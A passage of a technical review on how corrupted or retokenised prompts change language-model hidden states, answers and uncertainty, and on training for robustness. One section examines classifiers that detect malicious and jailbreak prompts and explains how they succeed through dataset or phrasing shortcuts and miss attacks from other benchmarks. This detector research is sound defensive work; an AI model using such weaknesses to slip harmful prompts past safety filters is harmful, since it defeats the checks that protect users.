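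Outputs and surprisal can at least be compared at rates of 5% and 50%. With random tokens, the change at 5% was 27% of the change at 50% for outputs and 14% for surprisal. Outputs also changed proportionally more than surprisal at 5% with random words, synonyms and shuffling. But when the same surprisal values are converted to perplexity, the exponential of surprisal, the 14% becomes 0.3%, and a change that looked gradual looks like a threshold. An ordering based on these percentages therefore mostly reflects the choice of scale.

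Comparing yes-or-no events would be fairer, because their order within a prompt doesn't depend on any scale. As an experimenter corrupts a prompt one token at a time, the model's most likely next token changes at some point. A classifier trained on hidden states from uncorrupted prompts might stop identifying the prompt's subject before or after that change.

There is better evidence about which positions matter at each depth. Garg and Beck ran their arithmetic model on a corrupted sequence and restored clean hidden states at chosen positions. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the output about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the intact positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The pretrained models had a similar pattern, although the depth of the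 switch varied with the task. By the middle of a network, the hidden states of intact tokens can therefore affect the output more than those of the replaced tokens.

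## What do changes in geometry reveal about robustness?

When people call a model robust to corrupted text, they may mean that its hidden states barely change, that its answers stay the same, or that its answers stay correct. Token-corruption tests mostly measure hidden states, so they don't directly show whether the answers change or remain correct.

### Stable states, stable answers and correct answers

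A model can have accurate answers, stable answers or stable hidden states without having the other two. A model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question has perfectly stable answers, but with four options it is right only about a quarter of the time. Hidden states can change a lot in directions that don't affect the output, and a small change can flip an answer if the two leading options were nearly tied.

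| Kind of robustness | What to measure | How a poor model could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Stable states | similarity between clean and corrupted hidden states | give every prompt nearly the same hidden states |
| Stable answers | share of answers that don't change | always give the same answer |
| Correct answers | accuracy on corrupted prompts | start near chance, with little accuracy to lose |

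The last row applies when researchers report only the drop in accuracy, so they should report the accuracy itself too.

Some corruptions also change the correct answer. If a random token replaces "not" in "Which of these is not a mammal?", a model that keeps its original answer may be wrong. Once every token is random, no question remains, so a good model should become uncertain.

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) shows that a model's hidden states can change greatly without affecting its answers. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced the hidden states of all tokens except the last with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each vector. On a dataset about capital cities, neither change affected the answers when made after about 20 to 25 layers. By then, the last token had apparently gathered the information it needed, and the higher layers made little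 use of the other positions. The answers were robust because the model no longer relied on the damaged hidden states, not because it had repaired them.

### Are deep layers robust or insensitive?

Skean and colleagues found that random tokens changed prompt entropy less in Pythia's deeper layers than in its first few, and they suggest that the deeper layers are more robust. But if a layer's entropy hardly changes when random tokens replace an encyclopedia article, the layer may instead be insensitive to the loss of meaningful text, or prompt entropy may be a poor measure of that loss.

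Prompt entropy can stay the same even if every hidden state changes, and a massive activation can hide changes among the other tokens.

Corrupting every token is a useful test of whether a layer repairs noise, because no layer can recover a text with none of its original tokens left. If a layer repaired noise, its entropy should change little at low corruption rates, when the remaining words provide context, and more at high rates. If its entropy stays flat all the way to p = 1, repair can't be the explanation.

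A more direct test would compare the clean and corrupted hidden states of the tokens that the experimenter did not replace. If their similarity fell to 0.6 in an early layer and rose to 0.9 in a later one, that would be good evidence of repair. Skean and colleagues report only prompt entropy for this experiment. In GPT-2, random tokens at a rate of 30% changed more than half of the output, so any stability in its deep layers did not keep the output the same.

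In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found that their estimates of intrinsic dimension were robust to changes that destroyed a text's meaning but preserved its pattern of repetition. The estimates were extremely low for repetitive output from weak language models and extremely high for disconnected output. These results suggest that intrinsic dimension depends more on how a text repeats itself than on whether it makes sense.

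### Intrinsic dimension and surprisal

There is better evidence that geometry is related to a model's uncertainty. Viswanathan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of 2,244 ordinary prompts at each layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. In all four models, a prompt's dimension correlated positively with its average surprisal from the early layers on. In Llama, the correlation held for all three dimension estimators tested.

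They call the correlation strong but show its values only in a plot. Their p-values are all below 0.01, but with 2,244 prompts even a correlation of 0.06 would give a p-value that low, so the p-values don't show how strong the correlation is.

They explain the correlation in three steps:

1. The model multiplies each final hidden state by a matrix to get its logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. This step largely preserves dimension, and in Llama the log dimensions before and after it had a correlation of 0.98.
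2. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The entropy of those probabilities, or next-token entropy, is high when the model spreads its bets over many tokens. Its average over a prompt had a correlation of 0.6 with the log dimension of the logits.
3. Next-token entropy is the surprisal that the model itself expects. Averaged over a long prompt, it was close to the surprisal that the model actually had.

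For the softmax step, they give a toy calculation. Suppose D tokens are possible and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then the D-th harmonic number minus 1:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

| Possible tokens (D) | Expected entropy | Highest possible entropy (ln D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 40 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 100 | 4.19 | 4.61 |

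For large D, the expected entropy is about ln D − 0.42. Viswanathan and colleagues treat D as the dimension, although D probabilities that sum to one have only D − 1 degrees of freedom. Ten dimensions would therefore mean 11 tokens and an expected entropy of 2.02, so the difference is small.

The toy result depends on the assumption that more dimensions mean more possible tokens. In general, dimension doesn't determine entropy. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves their intrinsic dimension unchanged, because the estimators use only ratios of distances. But for three tokens with logits of 1, 0 and 0, the same scaling lowers the entropy from 0.98 to 0.001. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof for realistic logits.

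The explanation is also incomplete for early layers. The paper reports that dimension in the internal layers has a correlation above 0.6 with dimension in the last layer. But if early dimension had a correlation of 0.6 with last-layer dimension, and last-layer dimension had the same correlation with surprisal, the correlation between early dimension and surprisal could be anything from −0.28 to 1, so the link observed in the early layers still needs its own explanation.

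The third step can fail on corrupted prompts. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 1,000 tokens. Its next-token entropy is 1.02 nats. If a random replacement turns out to be one of those 1,000 tokens, the surprisal is 9.21 nats. Average entropy and average surprisal are close on ordinary text because the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Random tokens remove that match, so a link between dimension and surprisal on clean prompts may not hold on corrupted ones.

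### A conflicting result

Pedashenko and colleagues ran 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens through Gemma 2 2B and estimated dimension with a method from topology. They found that dimension and surprisal were essentially uncorrelated once they controlled for text length.

Text length can't explain the correlation Viswanathan and colleagues found, because all their prompts had 1,024 tokens. The two studies used different models and estimators, which could account for the disagreement, and the choice of texts might also matter. Pedashenko and colleagues still saw some relationship among texts with very low dimension, even though they excluded texts with estimates below 2 or above 18. The Pile contains a lot of code and other repetitive material, which is easy to predict and probably has a low dimension. A group of such prompts could produce much of the correlation.

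Computing the correlation separately for each of the Pile's 22 sources would test this. If the correlation disappeared within sources, dimension would mostly reflect the kind of text.

### Curvature and next-token entropy

Curvature correlates more weakly with uncertainty, but researchers have tested it by intervening. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) studied GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. For each token, it averaged the three most recent angles in the path of hidden states and compared that average with next-token entropy.

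Sharper turns correlated with greater uncertainty, most clearly in the middle layers, where the paths were straightest. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy. In those layers, the length of the hidden states and the distance between successive ones predicted entropy less well. In Pythia, the correlation became much stronger about 0.7% of the way through training, when the paths in the early and middle layers also began to straighten.

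To test whether curvature affects entropy, King and colleagues nudged the hidden state of one token in a middle layer and let the model continue from there. They tried 300 nudges per token, each a fifth as long as the step to the next token's hidden state. When the nudges followed directions in which the path had already been moving, those that increased curvature tended to increase entropy. Curvature and entropy showed no reliable relationship when the nudges were in random directions or along the directions in which hidden states vary most overall.

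This is evidence that directions along the path matter to the output. It is weaker evidence that curvature itself causes the effect, because a nudge along the path also changes how closely the token's hidden state resembles those of its neighbours. In Pythia's late layers, the relationship reversed and the nudges scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

King and colleagues also trained nine small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens. They penalized curvature in layers 7 and 8 in three of the models, rewarded it in another three, and trained the other three normally.

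| Training | Curvature in the middle layers | Next-token entropy | Prediction loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for curvature | lower | slightly lower on all three datasets | about the same |
| Reward for curvature | higher | slightly higher on two of three datasets | about the same |

The entropy comparison included only sentences where both kinds of training had changed curvature as intended, so the average effect over all sentences might be smaller.

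Lower entropy isn't necessarily an improvement. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and further training then lowers its entropy but not its loss, the model has become overconfident. King and colleagues leave open whether straighter paths improve calibration, robustness or task performance.

### Prompt entropy and test scores

The link between geometry and correct answers is weaker still. Skean and colleagues (2024) compared prompt entropy with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama 3 8B tended to score higher on subjects with lower entropy in its intermediate layers (correlation −0.43). They found no such relationship in Mamba2-8B. They suggest that Llama does better because its intermediate layers compress information more effectively and discard irrelevant details.

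With 57 subjects, a correlation of −0.43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.62 to −0.19. The relationship is probably real, but it accounts for only about 18% of the variation between subjects.

Prompt length could explain part of the negative correlation between entropy and accuracy, because normalised entropy rises with prompt length when the first vector has a very large norm. If Llama also did worse in subjects with long questions, entropy and accuracy would be negatively correlated even if compression played no part.

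The Mamba result is little evidence about whether entropy correlates with accuracy, because the model scored close to chance. Mamba2-8B scored 26.76% overall, compared with 63.85% for Llama, and guessing would give about 25%. In a subject with 100 questions, luck alone would move a guesser's score by about 4 points either way, so there was almost no real variation in accuracy for entropy to correlate with.

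Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer's hidden states were for 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. Using the best layer for each task instead of the last one raised the average score from 49.8% to 53.3% in Pythia-410M and from 46.9% to 50.9% in Mamba 130M. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates both gains. Mamba 130M gained as much as Pythia, although the larger Mamba 370M has a fairly flat entropy curve. This suggests that a layer probably doesn't need low prompt entropy to be useful.

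All of these scores come from clean prompts. To connect geometry with robustness, an experimenter would have to corrupt the exam questions and check whether the prompts whose geometry changed most were also the ones the model began to get wrong.

### Can dimension flag malicious prompts?

Viswanathan and colleagues tried using geometry to detect malicious prompts before the model responds. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, recorded the intrinsic dimension at every layer, and trained a linear classifier on this profile. They used up to 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts from each of three datasets, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

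For comparison, they trained a second classifier on next-token entropy at each layer. They got those entropies from the tuned lens, a method that translates the hidden states of intermediate layers into next-token predictions. The next table shows the accuracy of both classifiers.

| Dataset | Dimension, 500–1,000 tokens | Dimension, 100–500 tokens | Entropy, 500–1,000 tokens | Entropy, 100–500 tokens |
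|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 0.94 | 0.79–0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97–0.98 |
| JAILBREAK | 0.92 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.65 | 0.88–0.98 |
| ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |

On the longer prompts, two models built to detect unsafe text did much worse. Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.53 and 0.80, and ShieldGemma between 0.52 and 0.67. The comparison favours the new classifiers, because they were trained on examples from the same datasets and the two safety models were not.

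The JAILBREAK results are hard to reconcile. Longer prompts make dimension estimates more reliable, which could explain some of the dimension classifier's rise from 0.59–0.68 to 0.92, but not the entropy classifier's fall from 0.88–0.98 to 0.65. The two values for longer prompts may simply have been swapped. If so, dimension scores 0.65 on JAILBREAK, well below the 90% to 95% that Viswanathan and colleagues claim. Their separate results for prompts of 500 to 600 tokens also look reversed, because dimension overtakes entropy on both MALICIOUS and ATTACK, and swapping the values would continue the trend from shorter prompts. Only the code or the original results could confirm a mix-up.

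The ATTACK source contained only attacks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign texts from the Pile. The classifier could therefore succeed by distinguishing instructions to a chatbot from articles, code and web pages, without detecting anything malicious.

Dimension is well suited to that shortcut because it varies with genre. Pedashenko and colleagues found average dimensions of about 8 for scientific prose and 10.5 for creative and opinion writing. If each genre had a standard deviation of 1, a single cut-off at 9.25 would separate them with 89% accuracy.

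Classifiers trained directly on hidden states have failed in this way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate malicious from benign prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, one classifier was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from its training datasets. It detected only 29% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 42% in AdvBench, two datasets not used in its training. On new prompts from its training datasets, a basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the hidden-state classifiers, usually above 95%.

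Wang and colleagues then made the malicious prompts harmless but kept their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A classifier for the same Llama model labelled only 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as benign. It labelled 96% as benign after the researchers reworded them, which shows that it had mostly learned how the malicious prompts were phrased.

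Dataset design can encourage such shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reviews 18 datasets for training and testing detectors and warns about those that contain only malicious or only benign prompts. If a training set combines several of these, a classifier can get the label right just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested their classifiers across datasets and report that the dimension classifier transferred well, particularly when trained on MALICIOUS or ATTACK. This suggests that a quirk of one dataset doesn't fully explain its performance. But the attacks in all three datasets may share a style, such as long role-play instructions. A better test would include harmless prompts in the same style and compare the results with those of a word-counting classifier.

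Even a genuine accuracy of 92% would be too low for the classifier to work as a filter on its own. If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and the classifier is right 92% of the time on both malicious and benign prompts, only about one in 88 of the prompts it flags will be malicious. A model could also have an unusual dimension profile on a malicious prompt and still do what the prompt asks, so detecting an attack doesn't show that the model resists it.

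### Does training on varied tokenisation help?

Training can make a model's answers more consistent, at least when the test resembles the training. The clearest evidence comes from tests that split the same text into different tokens. A tokenizer might always treat "revolution" as one token, although its vocabulary also contains the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Using the pieces changes the model's input but not the text, so the correct answer stays the same.

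Tao and colleagues had already found that their language models responded similarly to one another under word noise but differently under character noise, and they attribute this difference to tokenisation.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When trained with ordinary tokenisation, the model was 94.0% accurate on ordinarily tokenised questions, but its accuracy was 29.8 percentage points lower when they split each question into tokens at random.

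They then fine-tuned the model on text split in varied ways. StochasTok repeatedly picks a token and breaks it in two, which makes some splits more likely than others. Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split the whole text with a given number of extra breaks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the test questions were split randomly instead of in the ordinary way.

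| Extra splits per token in training | StochasTok | Uniform-K |
|---|---|---|
| none | −29.8 | −29.8 |
| 0.1 | −11.7 | −4.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.3 | +2.8 |

Accuracy on ordinarily tokenised questions stayed between 93.8% and 96.2% throughout, so the steadier models had not simply become worse at the task.

Training on varied splits also helped against an attacker who searches for the most damaging split. The attack reduced the ordinarily trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. The best model trained with Uniform-K lost about a quarter of its accuracy but still scored 69.6%.

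Steger and colleagues also compared the hidden states for different splits of the same common words. These states were closer together after training on varied splits, so their stability and the model's accuracy improved together. Insensitivity to differences between words is unlikely to explain this closeness, because a model that ignored those differences couldn't have stayed so accurate on questions about the words' letters.

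They also prove an upper limit on how much a change of tokenisation can affect a one-layer model's output. The limit depends on the size of the model's weights and the number of changes, but not directly on how the model was trained. Training on varied splits would therefore lower the limit only if it made the weights smaller.

The improvement was smaller without fine-tuning. When Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples with varied splits in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, its accuracy on randomly split letter questions rose from 70% to about 82%. On six broader benchmarks, most gains were only a few points. All the tests were question-answering tasks, so they don't show whether longer generated text would also become steadier.

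### Does training on random tokens help?

There is less evidence on training with random tokens, the kind of corruption most stress tests use. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained models with 134 and 336 million parameters on small datasets, repeating the same text many times. They replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones but still trained the models to predict the original next token.

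A model trained this way eventually memorises its data and gets worse at predicting new text. For the larger model, random replacement reduced this late deterioration by 35% on Korean web text and 38% on Japanese. The model's best loss at any point in training improved much less. With only two passes over the data, replacement made the best loss slightly worse on both datasets.

Shin and Kim measured loss only on clean text, so they don't show whether the models handled corrupted prompts better. Their theory does suggest how they might. For a simple source in which each token depends only on the one before it, the best prediction after seeing a possibly corrupted token c is

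Q = αP + (1 − α)π

Here P is the correct prediction if c is genuine, π is the average frequency of each token in the training text, and α is the probability that c is genuine. Training with noise therefore makes the model's predictions depend less on context and more on overall token frequencies. Its answers would change less under corruption, partly because they depend less on the prompt.

The model discounts rare tokens more than common ones. With a replacement rate of 15% and the 64,000-token vocabulary that Shin and Kim used for real text, a token that makes up 5% of the text is almost certainly genuine when it appears. For a token that occurs once in a million, α is only 0.27, so the model should mostly ignore it.

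That habit would help in a stress test that draws replacements evenly from the vocabulary, since most of them would be rare. It could hurt when a rare token belongs in the text, for example as part of an unusual name or technical term. An experimenter could check whether such training improves robustness more generally by testing the model with replacements drawn according to their frequency in ordinary text, and with clean questions whose answers depend on a rare word.
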